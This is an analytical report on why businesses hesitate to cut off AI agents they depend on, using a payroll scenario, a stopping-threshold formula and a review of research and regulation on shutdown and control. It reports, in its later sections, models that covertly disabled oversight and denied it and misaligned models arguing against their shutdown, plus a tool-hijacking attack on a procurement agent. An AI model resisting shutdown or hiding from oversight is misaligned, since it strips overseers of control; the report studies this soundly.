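# Why organisations hesitate to cut off an AI agent their business depends on

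## How a business comes to depend on an AI agent, and what cutting it off involves

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines an AI agent as a program, built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal people have set. Businesses use agents to answer customers, prepare wages and release software. Some of these businesses can no longer do the work properly without the agent, which makes it hard to stop one that has begun to look unsafe.

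Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its 3,000 employees every second Friday. On the Wednesday before payday, the payroll manager finds that the bank details of eleven employees have changed. None of them asked for a change, and the log attributes the changes to the agent. The agent may have malfunctioned, someone may have tampered with a tool it uses, or a clerk may have given it a spreadsheet with errors, and nobody can find out which by Friday. Stopping the agent could delay wages for all 3,000 employees, while leaving it running could let it alter more records and send some of the wages to a thief.

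She will not learn much from the log. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, sketches a similar case in procurement. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's excessive permissions, then modifies contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The attacker does all this under the agent's identity, so the records look legitimate.

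### What the agent holds

In this report, a trusted agent is an AI system that an organisation allows to act in its live systems without approving each step. The term describes the agent's permissions, so it applies even if the organisation thoroughly distrusts the agent.

Payroll products differ in how much they do without a person's review. Rippling's assistant turns a messy spreadsheet of bonuses into a payroll run for a person to review, according to PYMNTS's *Payroll Leads AI Shift in the Back Office*. Other systems described in the same article update tax brackets and contribution formulas on their own and log the changes. Workday's payroll agent is in between. It retrieves data on workers and pay groups and performs actions for users, with "human intervention when necessary", according to Workday's *Concept: Payroll Agent* (2026).

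An agent needs permissions, such as the right to change a pay record or submit a payment file. It also needs tools, and the secret keys or tokens that prove its identity to other systems. Some agents can start other agents, called sub-agents, to handle part of a job. Organisations often grant all this too freely. In the agencies' procurement example, the company gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out having one run payroll.

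### What cutting it off takes

Cutting off an agent means ending its ability to act, by stopping it or withdrawing its credentials and permissions. In practice, the payroll manager needs to do both and then deal with whatever the agent has started.

Stopping the process is the easy part of cutting off an agent. Stephen Bigelow of TechTarget distinguishes a hard stop, which terminates the agent's connections and running software and revokes its keys, from a session quarantine, which suspends a suspect queue of transactions without crashing the agent. A quarantine would suit the payroll manager because she could hold every change to bank details while the wage calculations went ahead, provided the system keeps the two separate. Bigelow wants either command to take effect in fractions of a second, and he wants the switch to sit outside the agent's own reasoning so that the agent cannot override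 it.

But a stopped process can start again, on a schedule or when the next timesheet arrives, and anyone who has copied a working key can still use it. The business therefore needs to withdraw the agent's credentials too. If several agents share one key, revoking it stops all of them. Withdrawal can also fail without anyone noticing. In another of the agencies' examples, a customer-support agent keeps using authorisations that its system stored at start-up, so withdrawing a permission has no effect unless the system checks it again. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, a fresh check at every request, and a registry of approved agents, with access denied to any key missing from it.

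Sub-agents are harder to cut off, because an operator may not know they exist. The agencies warn that agents can start them in ways "not always visible to operators". OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* (2023) argued that the power to shut an agent down should extend to every sub-agent it has started.

Stopping an agent can leave work half-finished. The OpenAI researchers imagine a user stopping an agent that is arranging a five-person meeting and has sent two invitations. They suggest that the agent prepare a fallback procedure in advance, in this case a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen. An interrupted payroll run is harder to fix. If the agent has sent 1,400 of 3,000 payments, someone has to establish which ones before paying anybody else, and restoring the database to an earlier state does not bring money back from employees' accounts. For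 complicated work, the researchers concede, the cleanup might itself require an agent.

Withdrawal time, the time from the decision to remove an agent until it can no longer act, may range from under a second to most of a day, depending on how many keys and sub-agents somebody has to find. Repairing the interrupted work takes additional time.

### Three agents, from pilot to dependence

The manager would hesitate because of how the business came to depend on the agent. Business-process dependence means that a process cannot run acceptably without a particular agent. It has four sources, which develop at different times: the cost of an outage, the lack of a fallback, weakened human skills and hard-coded integrations. Suppose the same company has two more agents, one that answers customers and one that tests and releases software, and that all three began as pilots.

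During the pilot, the company could drop all three agents immediately. Clerks still run the payroll, and the payroll agent flags missing clock-ins and duplicate payments. The customer agent drafts replies for staff to edit. The software agent runs tests, and an engineer decides what to release. Paychex, a payroll company, recommends starting agents on work where mistakes are easy to correct, then adjusting as the team gains confidence.

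Even so, one source of dependence already exists in how agents are connected to other systems. The quick way is a hard-coded integration, which works with only one agent or model, so engineers must rebuild it before they can use another. Payroll has many steps where a business could add one. Zoho Payroll's *The State of AI and Technology in American Payroll* (2026), a survey of US payroll professionals, found that 17% of teams used four or more tools to complete a single pay run, and that in 36% of teams someone moved the results into the accounting system by exporting a file and importing it by hand. An agent that takes over this transfer is a convenience at first, but a few years later it may be the only working link between the payroll and accounting systems.

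Next the company lets the agents act, and an outage begins to cause harm, how quickly depending on the process. Customers write at all hours, so a queue forms within minutes of the customer agent stopping. A payroll outage does little harm in the week after payday, but two days before payday it could leave the whole staff waiting for their wages. When the software agent stops, new features come out late, which most companies can tolerate until they need to release an urgent security fix.

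At this stage the company still has a fallback, meaning people, software or another model that can do the agent's work when it is stopped. Usually the fallback is the staff who did the work before, and nobody planned it. This fallback then shrinks, often without anyone deciding that it should. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 leaders of customer service departments and found that 31% had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027, while 63% were reducing frontline headcount gradually as people left. The OpenAI researchers explain why a manager would find such reductions hard to resist, using the example of a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time and a few employees who handle the failures. A fault that took down every chatbot at once would halt loan approvals, but it is so rare that nobody inside the company can easily justify paying a larger staff to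 wait for it.

Companies may never have had enough payroll staff to fall back on if they cut off an agent. ADP's *The Potential of Payroll in 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,816 senior payroll leaders in 20 countries, found that 72% were reviewing how to run payroll with fewer people, and that 44% of those were exploring AI for this. But 68% said a shortage of payroll staff had affected their service. So some companies will bring in an agent because they cannot hire, and will have no former team to call back. In the same survey, 41% had a plan to protect payroll operations in every country they worked in, and another 49% had one for some countries.

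Employees can lose the skills needed to take over from an agent even if the company keeps them all. Gartner found that 85% of service leaders were giving their human staff wider responsibilities. This leaves a better fallback than layoffs would, because the staff are still there, but they are doing other work and the refund rules they once knew will have changed. A payroll clerk who has watched an agent apply two years of new tax tables has the same problem. Surveys disagree about how much practice software engineers still get. Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026) found that 57% of 500 engineering leaders still had a person review every line of AI-generated code, while a survey described in *Investments in DevOps tools and platforms start to accelerate in AI era* put the share that mandate human review at 43%. If nobody reads the code, a company may keep all its engineers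 and still have no one who could safely release it by hand.

By now, more systems are also connected to the agent. In the agencies' procurement case, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. If a budgeting agent relies on the payroll agent's totals in this way, stopping the payroll agent also disables the budgeting agent, and the payroll manager may not learn of the connection until the finance department calls.

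### How far businesses had gone by 2026

Most companies have not reached that last stage, at least not in payroll. The newest figures on agents in general come from a September 2026 survey of 513 US managers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The research firm Centiment ran the survey for Zapier, which sells automation software. Steele (2026) reports in *88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents* that 71% had agents in production, up from 40% a year earlier. Customer support was among the heaviest users at 57%, ahead of software engineering (44%), human resources (43%) and finance (41%). Among organisations that use agents, only 30% of leaders said the agents finished more than 60% of their tasks without human intervention.

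The 30% figure varied widely with integration. Where more than half of an organisation's agents belonged to larger automated workflows, 77% of leaders reported this degree of independence, compared with 8% elsewhere. Zapier sells such workflows, and the survey cannot show whether integration or independence came first. Still, the pattern fits the account above, in which autonomy and integration grow together.

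Larger companies are also more likely to report scaling up agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion were doing so in at least one business function, up from 27% in 2025. At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22%.

Surveys of AI use in payroll seem to conflict. In Zoho's survey, 7% of teams called AI central to their payroll process and 44% had not adopted it, whereas Symmetry's *AI in Payroll Statistics* (2026) reports that 78% of 300 payroll, compliance and HR technology professionals used AI extensively or were piloting it. Much of the gap arises because Symmetry's figure includes pilots. When Zoho's experimenters are counted with its regular users, 56% had at least tried AI. Symmetry's sample also included HR technology specialists, who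 are likely to be early adopters. ADP's figures cover specific tasks, and show 32% using AI for calculations such as tax and overtime. None of the three surveys measured how many companies let an agent run a whole pay cycle unsupervised, though 30% of Zoho's respondents expected agents of that kind to be among the biggest forces in payroll by 2029.

The best figures on trust come from an older survey. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025, with sponsorship from the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that 6% fully trusted agents to run core processes on their own, 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or noncore work. Adoption has risen a good deal since then, so the 6% figure is probably too low now.

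The payroll agent in the opening case therefore has more autonomy than is common. But a business can depend on an agent that is not fully autonomous. If an agent calculates every wage and then waits for a signature, it is under human control at each payday, yet the company may be unable to produce the figures without it.

### Unable and unwilling

The payroll manager can stop her agent but may choose not to. People who write about control of AI sometimes confuse this reluctance with being unable to stop an agent. The OpenAI researchers name two ways in which people might "lose the ability to shut down" an agent: it might copy its code to computers beyond its owner's reach, or there might be no viable fallback, much as nobody can shut down the electric grid without enormous disruption. Only the first removes the owner's ability to stop the agent. Without a fallback, the owner can still stop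 it but hesitates because of the disruption that would follow.

An organisation may also be unable to cut off an agent for more mundane reasons, such as a sub-agent nobody has noticed or a switch that sends its command over a network that is down. Engineers can fix these problems, but that doesn't help a manager who dreads facing 3,000 unpaid employees on Friday. The OpenAI paper proposes letting more than one party turn an agent off, including the company that supplies it and the operator of the data centre where it runs. This might help with both problems. It provides a backup if one switch fails, and it lets someone who doesn't have to face the employees make the decision, though that person may for that reason be too quick to turn the agent off.

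A rough test of whether dependence is stopping the manager is to ask whether she would cut the agent off if a competent replacement were immediately available for free. Without a replacement, she has to weigh a nearly certain disruption against a fraud that may not exist. Each of the four sources of dependence raises the stopping threshold, which is the probability of misbehaviour above which stopping at once does less harm than waiting.

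## The view that dependence will keep distrusted agents running

Several writers on AI safety and law expect hesitation like the payroll manager's to become common as businesses hand more work to agents. They fear that owners will leave agents running long after losing trust in them.

### Why stopping may get harder

Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that had begun posting abuse, 16 hours after its release in 2016. Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientists that produced false statements, after three days in 2022. In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams pointed out that neither system had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. They worried that companies "may become less willing to pull their models" once many applications relied on them.

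Their paper is about developers, who withdraw a model from all their customers at once. A withdrawal can break the customers' applications, and in some industries people could die as a result. The customers may then move to a competitor, perhaps one that still offers an equally risky model. O'Brien and colleagues expected the problem to worsen as models gained users and moved into more sensitive work, with customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators pressing developers to keep them running. This was one reason they also proposed restrictions milder than shutdown. But their only examples of actual withdrawals are Tay and Galactica, which were both new. Without an older, well-integrated model for comparison, the two cases are not evidence that integration slows withdrawal. The paper lists the concrete harm of pulling a model among its open research questions.

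Unlike the developer, a company that uses an agent has much of the outage inside its own business when the agent is shut off. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) examine this position in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, using STAMP, a safety engineering method that treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it, and the analyst looks for ways each part of that loop could fail. One failure on their list is a person who knows that a system should go offline but is unwilling to act because of dependence on it. They place this failure in the controller's decision-making, so a better off switch would not fix it.

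They describe four kinds of dependence. Dependence is economic when the company relies on the system for revenue or a competitive advantage, operational when important services would stop without it, and political when powerful investors resist limits on it. It is psychological when decision-makers have staked money and reputation on a project and are slow to admit that it has gone wrong. The payroll manager's dependence is operational. Her finance director, who chose the agent and told the board how much it would save, may also be psychologically dependent, and would hesitate to cut it off even if a competent replacement were free.

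Barrett and colleagues also describe organisations that relax their safeguards after a long period without accidents, mistaking good luck for proof that the safeguards were unnecessary. This could make dependence worse, since people stop worrying about an agent during the same quiet months in which the company comes to rely on it. The analysis is qualitative, and its only worked example, an intelligence agency that uses agents to scan chat messages for bomb threats, is hypothetical.

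Dependence also makes it harder to use termination, one of the few sanctions that work on an AI agent. A business owner can control a human agent by ending the relationship, seeking legal penalties or threatening the agent's reputation. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that penalties and disgrace are hard to apply to AI agents, which do not by default value money, freedom or standing. Kolt warns that termination, the remaining option, may be "costly or impractical" where stopping the agent would cause large economic losses. By contrast, a company that cannot do without its only payroll clerk can still threaten the clerk with prosecution. Kolt's argument is legal reasoning and includes no figures on how often owners have wanted to terminate an agent but held back.

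Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a situation close to the payroll manager's. An organisation with no workable substitute for an AI system may find it increasingly hard to intervene, even though it still has the right to switch the system off and access to the machines. They name six factors that affect whether people can intervene in practice, including how much important work depends on the system and whether an independent fallback exists, but they do not measure these factors or say how they combine. They also call the outcome "not inevitable", because fallbacks, retained expertise and tested transitions can make stopping easier. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, warning that people may be unable to shut down AI built into power grids, communication networks or the financial system without "civilizational-disrupting costs".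 However, it is discussing superintelligent AI, so its warning is only distantly relevant to a payroll agent.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give a reason why one company's problem could become a problem for all. They argue that companies which insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to competitors that cede control to AI. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it can do the work. A company could therefore lose the skills it would need to replace an agent before it has bought one. If its competitors had lost those skills too, it would find no experienced payroll clerks to hire in an emergency. Kulveit and colleagues think that such pressures, acting together in the economy, culture and the state, could cause an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence".

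Their case is mostly argument. Their few statistics, such as labour's roughly 60% share of US GDP for more than a century, show how much the economy still relies on people but cannot show that this reliance will end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their scenario and a similar one, arguing that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. This objection has less force for a single company, which can become dependent on agents that already exist.

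### The stopping threshold

Leaving a suspect agent running is sometimes the right decision. Suppose a company can either stop an agent today or withdraw it in an orderly way over T days. Let p be the probability that the agent is misbehaving, and h the harm it does per day if it is. The expected harm during an orderly withdrawal is then p × h × T. Let C, the stopping cost, be the extra loss from stopping today instead of after the planned withdrawal. C excludes expenses the company would have either way, such as the price of a replacement. The orderly withdrawal is the better choice when p × h × T is less than C.

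Stopping at once is cheaper when

p × h × T > C

and dividing both sides by h × T gives the stopping threshold:

p > C / (h × T)

If stopping an agent immediately would cost $2 million, misbehaviour would cause $500,000 of harm a day and a planned withdrawal would take 14 days, then misbehaviour throughout the withdrawal would cost $7 million. Stopping immediately is therefore the better choice only when the probability of misbehaviour is above 2/7, or about 29%. An owner who thinks the probability is 20% should choose the planned withdrawal, because its expected harm is $1.4 million and stopping costs $2 million. If a fallback reduces the stopping cost to $200,000, the threshold falls to about 3%, and the same owner should stop the agent immediately, even though it is no more dangerous than before.

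Dependence can also push the threshold above 100%. If stopping costs $8 million and two weeks of misbehaviour would cost only $7 million, the company loses money by stopping at once, even when it is certain that the agent is misbehaving. No evidence about the agent's conduct could then justify an immediate stop on financial grounds. In its strict form, the view that dependence will keep distrusted agents running is correct wherever C is larger than h × T.

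The payroll manager could try the same calculation. Suppose the average employee takes home $2,000 per pay period, so Friday's run comes to $6 million, and stopping the agent would cost $150,000 in emergency payments and extra work. If the fault affects only the eleven employees she knows about, a thief gets at most $22,000, so stopping the agent would cost more than the theft. If the agent could misdirect a tenth of the payroll, or $600,000, stopping it is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above 25%. If it could misdirect the whole payroll, the threshold is 2.5%. She doesn't know which case applies, so how much the agent's permissions let it do matters to her decision at least as much as how likely it is to be at fault. It would be better to hold only the changes to bank details, but the system may not let her do that separately.

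The formula spreads the harm evenly over the days, but Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software malfunctioned in 2012, lost $440 million in under an hour, according to O'Brien and colleagues. If a loss of that size is possible and stopping costs $2 million, the threshold falls below half a percent, and the length of the planned withdrawal hardly matters. The formula also assumes that nobody learns anything while the agent keeps running. If an investigation could settle the question by Friday, the owner who waits risks two days of harm rather than fourteen. Finally, the formula treats a small chance of ruin as equivalent to a certain loss with the same expected value, which few companies would accept.

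Negligence law similarly weighs the burden of an available precaution against the seriousness of the harm, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They conclude that a responsible director could not authorise an agent capable of unforeseen, irreversible actions without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. This requirement would ensure that the company has a way to stop the agent, but it would not reduce the losses from using it, and the company's stopping threshold could still be 90%.

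### "Too critical to switch off"

There would be less to worry about if every owner applied the formula correctly, but the two losses look very different to the person choosing between them. The outage is certain and immediate, and everyone will know who ordered it. The harm from a misbehaving agent is uncertain, may come months later, and falls partly on other people. A manager who calls an agent "too critical to switch off" may have counted the full loss from the outage but only part of the harm.

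If the company bears only a share s of the harm, the threshold based on its own losses becomes C / (s × h × T). In the $2 million example, a company that bears half the harm would wait until it was 57% sure. If it bears a quarter, its threshold is 114%, so it would never stop the agent early, even though 29% is still the right threshold when everyone's losses count. This could happen with a customer-service agent that leaks personal data, because customers suffer most of the harm, while the company loses sales if it shuts the agent off.

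Self-interest can also make a company too quick to stop an agent. Late wages hurt employees before they hurt the employer, and a company that ignored this would stop its payroll agent too readily. But both the outage and the fraud would fall heavily on the staff, so it is hard to say whether self-interest would make the company too quick or too slow to stop the agent.

The certainty of a loss probably matters too. In one of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiments, published in 1979, 92% of participants preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses more on average. The questions were hypothetical and had nothing to do with software, but a manager deciding between a certain outage and a possible fraud faces a similar choice. Many people in that position would take the gamble and leave the agent running.

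Fear of blame adds to the pressure to keep the agent running. If the payroll manager stops it and it turns out to have done nothing wrong, 3,000 people will know that she delayed their wages for nothing. If it would have stolen money, hardly anyone will notice the theft she prevented. If she leaves it running and it steals, she can share the blame with the supplier, the IT department and whoever approved its permissions. The law may offset some of this pressure. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made unauthorised, irreversible actions by agents foreseeable. A director who left a suspect agent running would then find it difficult to claim that nobody could have expected the damage.

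The manager may also get some of her figures from the agent. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reviews experiments in which models covertly disabled their oversight and then denied it. Such concealment could lead an owner to underestimate p. An agent's advice could also inflate C. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes transition risk, sunk cost and users' dependence among the practical-sounding objections that a misaligned model might raise to a shutdown. These objections can also be true, as when a payroll agent warns that shutting it down will delay wages. The sensible course is to get the estimate of the stopping cost from people who have tried to run the process without the agent.

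### The comparison with bank rescues

Governments have made similar decisions about financial companies considered "too big to fail". On 15 September 2008 the US government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and a day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. Rescuing a financial company avoids immediate damage but may cause harm later, partly because other companies expect to be rescued too and take greater risks. Dependence on agents could have a comparable effect, because a business that believes no regulator would dare to order its agent off has less reason to pay for a fallback.

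The comparison with a bank rescue fails because leaving an agent running doesn't fix whatever made the company distrust it. New capital makes a bank better able to pay its debts, and a government can replace the managers while the branches stay open. The company can't easily remove the part of the agent it distrusts and keep the rest, because the same model makes the decisions and does the work.

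A failing bank can bring down its creditors, and frightened depositors may withdraw their money from healthy banks. If one company stops its payroll agent, by contrast, its employees and perhaps their landlords suffer, but other companies still pay their staff. The company also suffers much of the harm from its own decision, whereas a government rescuing a bank spends public money on someone else's business.

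A company whose model runs agents at thousands of businesses is more like a large bank than a single agent is. Withdrawing the model would interrupt all of those businesses on the same day, including ones that might otherwise have lent each other staff or taken over each other's work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that society might impose obligations on AI companies that grow with their systemic importance, so that none becomes too big to fail. Such obligations would help because a business can prepare to lose its own agent but can do little about other businesses losing theirs at the same time. However, the bank analogy makes stopping a single agent in a single company sound harder than it is.

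### When the agent's powers grow as well

The pessimistic argument concentrates on C, but h often rises with dependence as well, because a company that depends heavily on an agent has often given it wide powers, which raise the harm it can do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains this with the theory of agency costs, which Jensen and Meckling set out in 1976. Widening an agent's rights to act saves the owner money on monitoring, because people review less of its work, but it also raises the residual loss, meaning the value destroyed when the agent's decisions differ from those the owner would have made. T is likely to rise too, since engineers have more connections to rebuild before they can complete an orderly withdrawal.

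The threshold therefore rises only if the stopping cost grows faster than h × T. The figures below are illustrative and start from the earlier example.

| Situation | Stopping cost (C) | Harm per day (h) | Planned withdrawal (T) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2 million | $500,000 | 14 days | 29% |
| Company has a good fallback | $200,000 | $500,000 | 14 days | 3% |
| Experienced staff leave, agent's powers unchanged | $6 million | $500,000 | 14 days | 86% |
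| Cost, harm and withdrawal time all double | $4 million | $1 million | 28 days | 14% |
| Cost quadruples, harm and withdrawal time double | $8 million | $1 million | 28 days | 29% |

If the cost of stopping, the harm and the time all double, the threshold halves, because harm is multiplied by time. The company should then stop its agent on weaker evidence than before, even though stopping costs twice as much.

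The row that fits a real company depends on how the company became dependent. Costlier outages, a missing fallback and weakened skills all raise C without giving the agent any new power. Hard-coded integrations raise C but also lengthen T, and the two effects partly cancel out. An agent that calculates every wage but needs a person's signature may therefore have a very high threshold. If it can also change bank details and send the payments, h is larger and the threshold could be much lower. The link between integration and independence in Zapier's survey suggests that C and h often grow together, but nobody appears to have measured which grows faster.

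A falling threshold should not reassure anyone much. An owner whose suspicion is exactly at the threshold expects to lose C whether or not they stop the agent. C is $2 million in the starting case and $4 million when everything has doubled, so the decision has become more expensive even though it takes less evidence to justify stopping. The owner may also fail to notice that the threshold has fallen. Managers see how much the company needs its agent every time there is a brief outage, but they don't see h growing until something goes wrong. They could then become more reluctant to stop the agent when they should be less reluctant.

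### What incident records show

The only sizeable dataset relevant to the question comes from Perez, who examined about 1,400 incidents of AI harm from a public database. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each incident under rules Perez had fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system.

This supports the pessimists less than it seems to, because dependence is not among the causes Perez identifies. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, either the legal authority or the technical capacity to stop the system was missing. Authority was usually the gap when the harm was informational, economic or social, as with deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores. For physical harm and for agentic systems, the gap was mostly technical. Stops also became more likely as systems became more autonomous,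 which counts against the expectation that reluctance to stop them increases with autonomy.

The result counts against the idea that dependence already explains most failures to stop harmful AI. It is weaker evidence about businesses like the payroll manager's, because many of the incidents involved deepfakes, which no one depends on to get paid. An owner who had both the authority and the means to stop an agent but preferred to keep it would also fit neither of Perez's explanations, so a study that sorts incidents by gaps in authority and means could easily miss reluctance.

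Recent withdrawals do not fill the gap either. Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model in June 2026, three days after its public release, because of a government order. Like Tay and Galactica, the model was also too new for many businesses to depend on it. A proper test would need older agents whose owners were free to choose whether to stop them, and a record of what each owner expected to lose by doing so.

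## The view that dependence is a continuity problem that preparation can solve

Regulators, auditors and the engineers who keep large computer systems running tend to see trouble like the payroll manager's as a failure of planning. In their view, the manager hesitates on Wednesday because nobody arranged another way to pay people on Friday. Businesses already prepare to lose a supplier, a data centre or the one employee who understands the accounts, and they can prepare to lose an agent in the same way. People who hold this view therefore expect the loss from stopping an agent to depend mostly on what the company did in the months before anyone became suspicious.

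Some pessimists accept that preparation makes it easier to stop an agent. The two sides disagree about whether companies will pay for preparations before they need them, and whether the preparations will work when needed.

### What each preparation changes

An inventory lists a company's agents and, for each one, the keys it holds, the systems that use its output and the person who may order it to stop. It mainly shortens the withdrawal time. With an inventory, the payroll manager would not spend Wednesday afternoon looking for sub-agents and forgotten keys. She would know before she acted whether the decision was hers to make and that the budgeting agent would stop too.

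An exit plan is a written and tested procedure for leaving a supplier or system, including at short notice. For payroll, the first steps might be to hold the payment queue, revoke the agent's keys, work out which payments have already gone out and call the bank. The plan can also set in advance how much evidence is enough to stop the agent, for instance by requiring a stop after any unexplained change to bank details. A manager who follows a rule her directors approved has less to fear if the stop proves unnecessary, so the plan may reduce the fear of blame as well as the time an exit takes.

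A second model that is ready to take over lowers the stopping cost. In the earlier example, a good fallback cut that cost from $2 million to $200,000 and the stopping threshold from 29% to 3%. Besides signing a contract with another developer, the company needs engineers to connect the new model to the payroll tools, test it on past pay runs and set up credentials that stay inactive until needed. If they start this work only after the first agent has stopped, the company has an outage until they finish.

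A manual procedure can be much cruder and still help. The payroll manager could send the bank the payment file from the previous payday and correct the differences later. Overtime would be wrong and new starters would be missing, but nearly everyone would have most of their money on Friday. The old file would also not include the eleven suspicious changes to bank details, if they were all made after that payday. Somebody would need to know where the file is and how to submit it without the agent.

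In a rehearsed shutdown, the company turns the agent off and runs the process without it. For payroll, the week after payday would be a good time to try this. The rehearsal lets the company measure how much disruption stopping the agent causes instead of guessing, gives the clerks some practice and reveals connections missing from the inventory. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by engineers at Google, describes an internal service called Chubby that failed so rarely that other teams built software on the assumption that it would never fail. Google's engineers began deliberately taking it down in any quarter when it had been more reliable than promised, which exposed these dependencies soon after teams had added them.

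Having a replacement sooner affects the decision in a less obvious way. Suppose that stopping at once costs the company c for every day until a replacement works, and that the replacement takes as long as the planned withdrawal, T days. The stopping cost is then c × T, and the threshold becomes

p > (c × T) / (h × T) = c / h

so T cancels out. In the earlier example, $2 million over 14 days is about $143,000 a day, against harm of $500,000 a day. The threshold is 29% whether the replacement takes two weeks or two days.

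The company still gains a lot from the faster replacement. With a two-day withdrawal, stopping at once costs about $286,000 instead of $2 million. For an owner who puts the probability of misbehaviour at 20%, the expected harm from waiting falls from $1.4 million to $200,000. That owner should still wait, but only for two days. Stopping at once would be the better choice on the same evidence only if the company reduced c, the daily cost of being without the agent, as a manual procedure does.

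### Exit rules for banks and insurers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial businesses to prepare in many of these ways since January 2025. Legislators wrote the act with cloud computing and other outside technology services in mind, but it defines those services broadly enough to include an agent that a bank rents from a supplier.

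DORA requires these companies to keep a register of all their contracts for such services. Where a service supports a "critical or important" function, the company also needs an exit strategy that lets it end the contract without disrupting its business. It has to identify alternatives, write a plan for moving the work to another supplier or bringing it in-house, and test the plan sufficiently. The European Union's *RTS on ICT risk management framework* (2024), a set of detailed rules under DORA, also requires tests of continuity plans to assess whether critical functions can carry on.

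DORA requires contracts for critical services to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves elsewhere. This protection is valuable when a supplier has become expensive or is slowly going bankrupt. It is poorly suited to a case where the bank suspects the agent itself, because it keeps available the agent the bank wants to stop. The bank may decline to use the agent during that period, but then it needs a fallback from the first day.

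The UK's rules on a "stressed exit" come closer to the payroll manager's situation. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, uses the term for leaving a supplier during a disruption, such as the supplier's insolvency, that the firm cannot manage in other ways. It expects firms to document their exit plans and test them "as far as possible". It doesn't prescribe a method, because its concern is whether the firm's important services continue. A bank could therefore rely on clerks, older software or another model.

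Firms can find it hard to know which supplier to plan for. The PRA's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2026), an updated statement effective from 18 March 2027, warns that subcontracting can create dependencies that a firm is not fully aware of. A bank that buys an agent from a software company may depend on a model developer it has no contract with. The PRA wants firms to be able to see who is in this chain, and suppliers to keep up-to-date lists of their subcontractors.

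None of this would help the payroll manager unless she worked for a financial company. Even at a bank, the rules on exit might not cover her agent, because they focus on functions that matter to customers, the financial system or the firm's own soundness, and paying staff may not be one of them.

### The AI Act and NIST's guidance

The EU's AI Act applies across the economy, but its rules on stopping AI systems cover only those it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design such a system so that the person overseeing it can use a stop button or something similar to bring it to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26, an organisation using the system must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to consider that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

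Article 26 could require a company to stop a system even when the company calculates that waiting is better. A company that would stop the system only once it was 86% sure of the danger might have "reason to consider" it dangerous long before then, and the article contains no exception for organisations that would lose money by stopping. A possible fine also makes waiting more expensive. But the duty does not reduce the damage from the outage, so the company still needs a fallback.

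Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, the duties won't cover many business agents. An agent that calculates wages from fixed rules is probably not high-risk, though one that sets bonuses by monitoring employees' performance might be.

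The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems and to decide who is responsible for deactivating one that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use. It also asks for contingency processes in case high-risk AI from an outside supplier fails. A companion playbook suggests setting the thresholds for deactivation in advance and regularly reviewing plans for backup systems. It also cautions against removing systems indiscriminately, partly because other systems may depend on them. This advice closely matches the continuity view, but companies are not required to follow it.

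### The AI Kill Switch Act

A company that fully trusts its agent could still lose it if a government ordered the developer to stop the underlying model. On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

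Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 30 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before the new Congress begins in January.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. It places duties on a company that offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. An ordinary employer with a payroll agent would have no duties and face no penalties, but the agent would stop working if it relied on a model that the developer had to shut down.

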